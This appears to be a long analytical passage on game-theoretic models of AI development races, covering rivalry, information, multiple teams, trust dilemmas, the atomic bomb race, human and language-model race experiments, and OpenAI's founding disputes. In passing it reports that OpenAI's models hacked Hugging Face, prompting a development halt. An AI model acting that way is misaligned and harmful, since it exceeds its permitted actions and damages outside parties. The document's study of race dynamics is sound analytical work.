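Suppose that both teams start at total safety and have an enmity of only 0.1. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects a payoff of 0.95, the average of 1 and 0.9. A team that cuts its safety to 0.99 wins for certain and expects 0.99. The other team can then cut to 0.98, and so on. Both end with a payoff of 0, although each could have expected 0.95 if both had stayed at total safety.

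Identical firms can compete on price in the same way. If two shops sell the same product and customers always choose the cheaper one, each shop gains by charging slightly less than the other, until neither makes a profit. Two shops are enough to cause this, and a third makes no difference. But customers benefit from lower prices, whereas nobody, including the winner, benefits when AI developers compete by cutting safety.

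When neither AI does what its makers want, both victories are worth m under the earlier formula, so it makes no difference which group wins. But the groups' goals still caused the disaster, because two groups that didn't mind who won would have had no reason to cut their precautions.

This result depends on teams being able to make very small cuts in safety. A team with an enmity of 0.1 gains from a cut of 0.01 only while both teams' safety is above 0.2, so the undercutting could stop there. If the smallest possible cut is 0.1, the undercutting need not begin, because the same team would lower its expected payoff from 0.95 to 0.9 by dropping its safety from 1 to 0.9. Real precautions often come in large pieces, such as a two-month test that a company either runs or skips. Mild enmity may therefore do no harm between equals, but strong enmity still would. With an enmity of 1, a team gains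 from cuts of 0.1 until safety has fallen to 0.2.

Luck also helps. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a higher score raises a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Their symbol for the decisiveness of the race is m, written here as d because the earlier formula uses m for something else. When d is 10, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 73% of the time.

For two equal teams, a small cut in safety of size ε raises the chance of winning by dε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when (d/4)·e·s = 1/2, which gives

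**s = 2/(d·e)**, up to a maximum of 1.

With d at 10, equal teams choose a safety level of 0.2 when enmity (e) is 1, 0.4 when e is 0.5, and total safety when e is 0.2 or less. So when luck plays a part, the amount of enmity affects the safety level even between equals. The safety level falls to 0 only as d becomes very large.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as they near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a little extra effort would help. By 1942 the US could forecast the remaining time accurately, and it drastically increased funding. If AI follows the same pattern, companies that can be careful now may find it much harder once they know exactly what remains to be done.

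### What the teams know about each other

Real teams rarely know whether they are equal, so Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compare three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and each team knows every team's capability.

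When µ is small, the average risks of disaster with n teams are:

- no information: 1 − µ/(en)
- private information: 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), where µn means µ times n
- public information: 1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

The next table gives the risks for two teams when µ is 0.5. When e is 0.1, µ is large enough that the paper's other formulas apply to the no-information and public-information cases.

| Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
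|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

The race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead. Each then has an even chance of winning without cutting corners on safety, so half the time cutting corners would only make its own victory more dangerous.

When each team knows only its own capability, a team with a capability near 0 has almost nothing to lose by taking risks, so it takes almost no precautions and scores about 0. To beat it, another team must score above 0, so it must choose a safety level lower than its capability. With µ at 0.5, no team trying to win can choose a safety level above 0.5, which is why the risk remains at 70% even when the teams hardly mind losing.

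When everyone knows everything, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. If enmity (e) is low, even a narrow gap is enough to make the leader careful, so openness is safer than private knowledge at e = 0.5 and e = 0.1. Private knowledge can be safer when both skill (µ) and enmity are high. At µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 33% if teams know only their own capabilities and 42% if everyone knows everything.

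A race between equal teams becomes more dangerous when they learn that they are equal. If two teams each have a capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, both choose a safety level of 0.25 when neither knows the other's capability, but 0 when both know.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck strengthens the case for openness. With e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when d is above about 6. They use the Cold War to illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 the US had more than 1,000. After Sputnik, by contrast, everyone could see that the two countries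 were close in space technology, and the US launched its own satellite four months later.

These cases fit the model only loosely. They show that countries speed up when they think they are behind or nearly level, but missile counts don't measure how many precautions anyone dropped. Secrecy may also do more harm when rivals can watch and respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in that setting, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

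### More teams

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With µ at 0.5 and e at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 75% to 90% with no information and from 83% to 92% in the other two cases. When capabilities are public, this happens because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams would be on their own.

As an exception, adding teams lowers the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

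If the highest score always wins, adding more teams to a race between two exact equals makes no difference, because the two have already removed all safety. If luck matters, gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = n/((n − 1)·d·e), where n is the number of equal teams. With d at 10 and e at 0.5, a third team lowers the safety level from 0.4 to 0.3, and a fifth lowers it to 0.25. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) use newer models and also find that dividing the industry among more companies encourages speed. People who start a new lab because they distrust the existing ones, as OpenAI's founders did, may therefore make the race more dangerous for everyone, though *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that a cautious public entrant can sometimes help.

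### When one team fears the other more

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal enmities only as a possible refinement. The extension below is not in their paper, but it keeps their other assumptions.

Call the follower's enmity e_F. The follower still compares s − Δ with its payoff from letting the leader win, which is now (1 − e_F)s. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

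**s = Δ/e_F**, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader's own enmity no longer appears in the formula. The leader wins with more safety than the follower would offer, so it has no reason to let the follower win, however little it would mind losing.

Suppose that B would find A's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), while A would hardly mind B's (e = 0.1). A lead of 0.1 lets A adopt a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90% risk of disaster. The same lead would let B adopt total safety. Swapping the groups removes the danger, even though neither is more skilled or more careful by nature, because A would mind B's victory much less than B would mind A's.

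Enmity depends on what the follower thinks the leader would do with the AI. A might sincerely intend to share power, but if B doesn't believe it, B's fear still forces A to cut its precautions. A group with much worse intentions could build its AI safely if its rivals trusted it. That group would have a high a and a low u in the earlier formula, so the safest winner of a race may not be the best one for the world.

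The leader must also guess how much the follower fears it. If A thinks B's enmity is 1 when it is really 0.2, A chooses a safety level of 0.1 when it could have chosen 0.5 and still won. If A makes the opposite mistake, it chooses 0.5, and B, if it can see this, wins with a safety level just under 0.4. So the leader's own enmity matters again when it is unsure of the follower's, because a leader that would hate to lose has reason to assume the worst about its rival, while one that wouldn't mind much can risk being optimistic.

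Exactly equal competitors give up all safety only if each has some enmity toward the other. If A doesn't mind who wins, it can keep full safety while B cuts its own very slightly and wins. A has no reason to respond, so the undercutting stops after one step.

### How far the assumptions hold

The teams in the model choose once, at the same moment, and never respond to each other afterwards, whereas real companies do. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, but the timing shows how closely the companies watch each other.

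Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies that can adjust their speed continuously won't race forever if the risk of disaster is high, but will if it is low. A company may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition*. Repeated contact doesn't always help, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that it makes competition worse in a model of the US and China. A threat to race later also loses its force near the end of the race, because the other side might win before anyone could carry it out.

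Changing the order of the choices overturns the result for equals. Suppose A and B are equal, with an enmity of 0.5, and A publicly binds itself to total safety before B chooses. B then needs to cut its own safety only to about 0.99 to be sure of winning. A's expected payoff is about 0.5, compared with 0 if both had chosen at once, because A loses the race but B's AI almost certainly works. The commitment is worthwhile for A at any enmity below 1, provided A can't go back on it. If A can, B's cut gives A a reason to cut as well and the undercutting begins again, so between equals the ability to make a binding promise may matter more than good intentions.

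The model also assumes that one winner takes the whole prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* what would happen if companies promised in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If a company values those donations as highly as its own success, a promise to give away half cuts its effective enmity in half. A company with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 could then keep a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Between exact equals, halving a small enmity still leaves some, so only a promise to give everything away would work, unless luck matters or safety cuts have to be large. Bova and colleagues also warn that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

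The model may also be too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing team might have tested something dangerous before it lost. When both teams' precautions count equally, each team benefits less from its own and takes fewer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for teams with no information, this raises the risk from 75% to 87.5% when µ is 0.5 and e is 1.

Everyone in the model also agrees about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. In reality a group might doubt the danger, and such doubts can have the same effect as hatred. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.1 over a follower with an enmity of 0.1 could normally choose total safety. But if the follower thinks a disaster is only half as likely as it really is, it will race even against a leader that chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower believes that it could win at a safety level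 of 0.4 with a 70% chance of success, while letting the leader win seems worth only 0.675 to it. The leader can prevent the race only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, the same level as if the follower had hated it. Reassuring a rival about one's intentions won't help much if the rival also thinks the danger is exaggerated.

Groups might also differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies, since they tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer safety precautions when its rival is an autocracy than when it is another democracy, because it expects an autocracy to cut corners. But they assume this difference between governments rather than measuring it in AI projects. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that generals, scientists and political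 leaders within the same government may disagree about the risks, so a country may not have a single view for its rivals to respond to.

Finally, in the model, safety always slows a team down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes to create a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). For that to work, customers would have to notice which companies are safer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race with many rounds, in which faster teams win a larger share of the market but may lose all their income in a round if someone exposes their unsafe methods. Suppose an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival. It would take 60% of the market, rather than the half it would get by being careful too. But if the chance of exposure is more than one in six, it would earn less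 on average than by being careful, leaving aside the cost of precautions.

Carelessness can also slow a team down. Better security might have spared OpenAI its two-week halt after the Hugging Face incident. If teams can reach a safety level of 0.6 without losing speed, two exactly equal teams will undercut each other only as far as 0.6, since further cuts wouldn't help them win. Teams are most likely to skip slow precautions that customers never see, such as spending another three months finding out why a model behaved strangely in a test.

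## When fear of a rival outweighs a danger shared by all

Two evenly matched teams can drop all their precautions if they dislike each other even slightly, and a team with a lead can keep only as many precautions as its lead allows. But a team can decline to race, keep its precautions and accept a smaller chance of winning. Whether that is sensible depends on how much danger the race adds and what the team expects its rival to do.

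### The break-even point

Suppose again that A's world is worth 80, B's is worth 40 and a loss of control is worth 0. If neither group hurries, each has an even chance of winning, the AI does what its group wants with probability 0.9, and the expected outcome is 54. By racing, A could raise its chance of winning to 0.7, but the hurry would lower the probability that the AI does what its group wants from 0.9 to 0.5, whichever group won. The expected outcome would then be 0.5 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40) = 34, which is 20 points worse even though the better group is more likely to win.

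Racing is worthwhile only if a stays above about 0.79, the break-even point at which a × 68 = 54. Even if racing made A certain to win, a would have to stay above 0.675.

A worse rival justifies more risk, but less than one might expect. If B's world is worth 0, the break-even point falls to 0.64, so a race that lowers a to 0.5 is still a mistake. For A to gain from that race, B's world would have to be worth less than about −27, which means that A would much prefer a runaway AI to B's victory.

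All this assumes that B doesn't respond. If B races too, the odds return to even while *a* stays at 0.5, and the expected outcome is 30.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only if it expects the other to race.

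The argument against racing starts from the assumption that makes racing attractive, which is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A bigger advantage would also make the race more dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army would be the worst one to lose control of. Rival states might go to war to stop the project, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

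The example of A and B can be either game. The table gives A's expected scores, assuming that B sees A as A sees B, that racing by either group or both lowers a from 0.9 for whoever wins, and that a group racing alone wins 70% of the time. The last column shows how confident A must be that B will hold back for A to score higher, on average, by holding back too.

| A's score for B's world | a after racing | Both hold back | Only A races | Both race | Only B races | Confidence A needs |
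|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.85 | 54 | 57.8 | 51 | 44.2 | Never enough |
| 40 | 0.75 | 54 | 51 | 45 | 39 | 67% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 54 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 17% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 12 | 50% |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing adds so little danger that A gains from it whatever B does. The other rows are trust dilemmas. So two people who disagree only about how much danger racing adds can also disagree about whether the race is inevitable or a misunderstanding.

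*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the choice as one between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and suggests that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. With A's scores, those risks narrowly produce a trust dilemma. A joint pause is worth 60 to A and racing alone 57.8, so A would need to be about 76% sure that B would pause before doing so itself.

The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a rule for the case where holding back means that nobody builds the AI. If winning has value W and a disaster does harm D, the race becomes a trust dilemma once the risk of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% when a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% when the two are equally large. A commenter objected that W may be very large for the people who decide, because a leader who expects superintelligence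 to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever.

That rule doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, which matters to A and B because somebody builds the AI either way. When A's score for B's world drops from 40 to 0, the confidence A needs rises from 17% to 50%. A group with frightening goals can therefore push its rival into a race the rival would rather avoid, even if the group doesn't plan to race itself.

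Katzke and Futerman illustrate how this fear works with an example in which the US is about to build superintelligence. The US expects a 10% chance of losing control of the AI if it goes ahead. If it stops, it expects a 20% chance that China will build the AI, which it considers equally bad whether or not China can control it. Going ahead therefore looks less risky. Inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision without changing either country's goals.

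Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are feasible because the data centres would be enormous and inspectors don't need to make cheating impossible. The 17% in the table supports the second point, but the 67% shows it holds only if both sides believe racing is very dangerous. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about measuring progress, since AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two countries could therefore look at the same data centres and disagree about who was ahead.

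### The suicide region

A common hope is that a big enough danger will stop the race by itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a model in which it doesn't. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI, and the game ends when one of them does. If the AI works, the first player takes the prize, W. If it fails, both suffer the same damage, D. Deploying costs I. With the report's symbol a for the chance that the AI works, and nothing for second place, the expected payoffs are:

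- moving first: aW − (1 − a)D − I
- moving second: −(1 − a)D

The difference is aW − I. The damage cancels out because a player who waits suffers it too. Each player therefore wants to move first whenever W is greater than I/a, however bad a failure would be.

Suppose the AI works half the time, the prize is 100, the cost is 10 and the damage is 300. Moving first is then worth −110 and moving second −150. Both are heavy losses, but moving first is 40 better. If the damage is 3,000, the payoffs fall to −1,460 and −1,500, and moving first is still 40 better.

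A player with no rival would deploy only if the payoff were positive, which requires a prize above (I + (1 − a)D)/a. With damage of 300, that threshold is 320, whereas a player with a rival will deploy for any prize above 20. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Raising the damage to 3,000 raises the upper threshold to 3,020, so greater danger widens the range of prizes for which players knowingly make a bad bet.

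Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The payoff from waiting is about 0, so the damage lowers only the payoff from attacking. In Tan's race, waiting offers no protection from the other player's AI.

The temptation to move first is greater for a player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If A puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and B's at 0.4, moving first also prevents B's riskier attempt. That adds 0.1 × D to the advantage of moving first, or 30 when the damage D is 300 and 300 when it is 3,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified building AI in roughly this way. The people who worry most about a disaster, and trust themselves most to avoid one, therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. A and B may each believe that their own AI is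 the safer one, though at most one of them can be right.

The damage cancels only if B is certain to deploy when A waits. Suppose instead that B would also wait with probability q, leaving both with a payoff of 0. A then does better by waiting if q is above 27% when the damage is 300, or above 2.7% when the damage is 3,000. If A's restraint has some chance of preventing the disaster, a larger disaster gives A a stronger reason to wait.

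That explains most of the disagreement with Katzke and Futerman. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from moving first. Their players decide before a race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and assume the other will accelerate. Tan's result is better read as a description of what happens after trust is lost than as proof that the loss was unavoidable.

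The danger must also be the same whether or not A joins the race. In the table, a fell to 0.5 for both groups even when only one raced. If A's AI stayed at 0.9 while B raced alone, A would expect 35.6 by holding back and 30 by racing. A should then stay careful even though B doesn't, because a careful group that wins 30% of the time contributes more than a second reckless one.

Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI halted much of its development after its models hacked Hugging Face, and two months later the heads of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. But no company believed it would lose everything by halting briefly, so Tan's prediction has not been fairly tested.

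### The race for the atomic bomb

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) introduces its model of races to develop such technologies with an episode from 1942, when American and German physicists were both working on nuclear fission and some on each side feared a reaction that wouldn't stop. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, heard that a bomb might ignite the ocean, and at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later agreed to continue if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

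Polborn dismisses this precision as fantasy, because the physicists could have been using the wrong theory. A later hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one of its ingredients.

Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that the thought of turning the earth into a "glowing star" did not please Hitler. This danger was one reason Germany did not seriously pursue a bomb. Fear of Germany drove the Allies to continue their own work despite the same danger.

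Allied investigators discovered in late 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Americans tested theirs in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the war with Japan had given them another reason to continue, so better intelligence might not have stopped the project. But it would have removed the reason Compton and others had first accepted the risk.

### What newer models add

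In several models from 2026, companies can watch each other and adjust what they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. The companies care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end.

At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint can both be stable, so the companies may do either depending on what each expects of the other. In the restrained pattern, a leader that has gone far enough pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. At high levels of risk, restraint remains stable but all-out racing does not. This is the opposite of Tan's result, because here a company that pauses can expect its rival to have a reason to pause too.

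Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but companies may still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development. Secrecy makes restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that its rivals will give up first.

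Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the race itself. The model covers the period between AI that automates software engineering for machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits the computing power each lab puts into research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

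The labs go too fast for two reasons. Each wants the prize for arriving first, and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That average falls to 44% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%.

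These figures come from a scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever makes the labs race at the assumed speed. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other forces in the model can't explain. A more useful finding is that one lab's restraint does much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Forcing every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast they may go.

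Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that companies expect to gain from building general AI only when the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though they expect general AI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists behind the model, explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether it took part or not, so it may as well try to win. This is Tan's argument again, but in this model it applies only above the critical level. The model could also explain why company leaders call for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds every company would free them from a race they expect to harm them.

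Polborn, who also worked on that model, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the 2025 model, recklessness can be worst with just two rivals, because each extra competitor makes a small cut in safety less likely to change who wins. The later model divides a fixed pool of resources among more companies, which shifts them from safety to speed. Whether a third competitor makes things worse depends on which effect is stronger.

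The 2025 model shows more clearly why it matters who the competitors are. Each player gains by loosening its restrictions until they match the loosest anyone has chosen, since the shared danger depends only on the least careful player. All of them end up equally reckless, and the player that values victory most determines which levels of caution can last. Replacing that player could make every project safer, whereas swapping one moderate player for another has no effect.

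### Races with people and language models

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simple race, in the experiment they describe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of online volunteers each ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. The points for each round were:

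| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company that had gone further won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of its rounds that were unsafe. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group.

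In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe would get 59 points each. In the most dangerous version, a player who switched to unsafe once would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and would expect about 99 points. If both always chose unsafe in that version, each would expect about 7 points. As in the model of equal teams, each player is tempted to cut safety slightly more than the rival.

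In Domingos and Han's analysis of 338 participants, people chose unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. Both results contradicted the study's preregistered predictions. The rival's last move predicted their choices better. When a player had chosen safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Players who started with unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

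The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Domingos and Han found all these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

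Only a reckless winner can suffer the setback in this game, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of safe and unsafe development. A loser keeps its points. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would race in Tan's suicide region, where caution doesn't protect against someone else's mistake. It also can't show how players would respond to a rival whose plans they feared, because they all wanted the same prize.

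Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, the shares of unsafe choices were:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
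| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Behaviour differed greatly between language models, while people's measured attitudes to risk made no detectable difference to how they played. People still varied widely. The researchers sorted the records into eleven patterns of play and found people in all eleven, whereas the Claude Opus 5 records fell into only two.

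Players with similar averages could also be responding to different things. A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap between the companies.

A model may make few unsafe choices without having weighed the danger. Pham and colleagues tested another model, the small and now old Qwen2.5-7B, in detail on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Stronger models may do better, but the researchers did not give the seven players the same test.

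The prompt also affected how often the model took risks. In races among three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead. The rate fell to 6% when the prompt described its company's executive as very cautious about risk, and rose to 63% when the prompt described an executive who liked risk.

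## When a group's stated goals differ from its actual goals

The race models take each group's enmity as given. In practice, a group has to estimate how bad a rival's victory would be, which depends on what the rival would do with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Often the group's main evidence is what the rival says it plans to do, and a rival with bad plans has a strong incentive to misrepresent them.

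### How the gap opens

Suppose group A promises to build a world worth 80. If it kept the power and profits for itself instead, the world would be worth 40, the same as the one B would build. A could be lying or could change its mind, financial pressure or competition could force it to break its promise, or somebody else could take over its project.

If A is lying, u_A is really 40, and replacing A with B would change nothing. Someone who thinks A is honest with probability p should expect A's world to be worth 40 + 40p. If the AI does what its group wants 90% of the time, A's victory is better than B's by 36p points. So someone who thinks A is equally likely to be lying or honest should care half as much about A winning as someone who is certain A is honest.

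A change of mind is harder to foresee, because A would pass any test of its honesty today. The change may also be an improvement. A group that promised to publish its AI might later learn that the AI could help people make weapons, and keeping the promise would then lower u_A. The worrying case is a group that intends to give up power but, once it has power, finds reasons to keep it a little longer.

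Under pressure, A still wants what it said it wanted but can no longer pursue it. Investors may demand returns, or a rival may release a product that A has to match. Pressure can lower a_A as well as u_A, since a group short of time and money may also skip tests. Pressure also tends to make groups alike. If staying in the race costs tens of billions of dollars, every group still in it depends on people who have that much money.

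A takeover replaces A's goals with those of someone else, such as an investor, a faction of the staff or a government. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, outlined the organisation's future in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. It would be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)".

If the same government would take over either A's or B's project with probability t, the expected difference in value between the outcomes is (1 − t)(u_A − u_B), where u_A and u_B are the values of the worlds A and B would create without a takeover. If those values are 80 and 40, the difference is 40 points when no takeover is possible, 28 when t is 0.3 and 4 when t is 0.9. Two companies in the same country may therefore produce similar outcomes even if their aims are very different.

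Doubts about A also affect the race before anyone wins. The greater the follower's enmity, the less safety the leader can maintain, and that enmity depends on what the follower believes. B's fear is the same whether A is lying or is honest but will probably lose control of its project.

### What a promise is worth as evidence

Here, a group is benign if it would use its AI as it says, and self-serving if it wouldn't. If group B is 50% sure that group A is benign, and benign and self-serving groups would all make the same promise, B should still be 50% sure after hearing A make it.

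Suppose A makes a sacrifice, such as giving outsiders a veto over its launches, that 80% of benign groups would make but only 20% of self-serving ones would. Out of 100 groups, half benign and half self-serving, 40 benign groups and 10 self-serving ones would make it. Since 40 of those 50 are benign, seeing A make the sacrifice should raise B's confidence that A is benign from 50% to 80%. The next table shows how this result changes with the share of each kind of group that would make the sacrifice.

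| Benign groups that take the step | Self-serving groups that take it | B's belief if A takes it | B's belief if A doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |

To show that a group is benign, the step has to set back self-serving groups more than benign ones. The veto does this by taking away a power that only a self-serving group plans to abuse. Expense alone isn't enough, because a self-serving group that expects to own the future might think a billion-dollar gift to hospitals is worth the money.

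The result also depends on how much B trusted A to begin with. If B is only 10% sure that A is benign, the same step raises its belief to 31%, and a second, independent step of the same kind raises it to 64%. Groups that distrust each other most therefore need several such steps before they notice much difference.

The effect on safety can be large. Suppose A leads by 0.1, and B's enmity would be 0.1 if it knew A was benign and 1 if it knew A was self-serving. If A would take the same precautions either way, B acts on the average of the two, weighted by how likely it thinks A is to be benign. If B thinks this is 50% likely, its enmity is 0.55 and A can maintain a safety level of 0.18. At 80%, B's enmity is 0.28 and A can maintain 0.36. If A had the chance to take the step and didn't, B's belief would fall to 20% and A could maintain only 0.12.

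By making a sacrifice, A can show only what it is like now. If B is 80% sure that A is benign, but thinks a benign group has only a 50% chance of keeping both its goals and its control until it wins, B should think there is a 40% chance that A will keep its promise. To raise that figure, A has to restrict what it can do later.

### OpenAI's founders and their doubts about one another

OpenAI is the best-documented case, because a lawsuit between two of its founders put their private emails on the public record. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it when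 the right use wasn't obvious.

The plan in Altman's email was based on the assumption that it matters who controls transformative AI. The email is weak evidence about Altman's goals, because someone would write it whether they feared Google's power or wanted that power and needed a rich partner to get it.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cost billions of dollars and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. By OpenAI's account, Musk then demanded a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly. He proposed a board that would grow to about sixteen people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

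On September 20, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, emailed Musk and Altman to object to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. The founders already worried that Demis Hassabis, head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and Brockman and Sutskever argued that such a structure made no sense as a response. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they feared he would keep control anyway, "despite current intent to the contrary".

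That phrase describes a change of mind. Brockman and Sutskever were judging what the structure would allow, so they could turn down the terms without thinking Musk was lying. Their evidence was a smaller inconsistency, that Musk said he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge.

They had doubts about Altman too. His stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. In the same email, they admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their own decisions, and that this was why they hadn't challenged Musk over control sooner.

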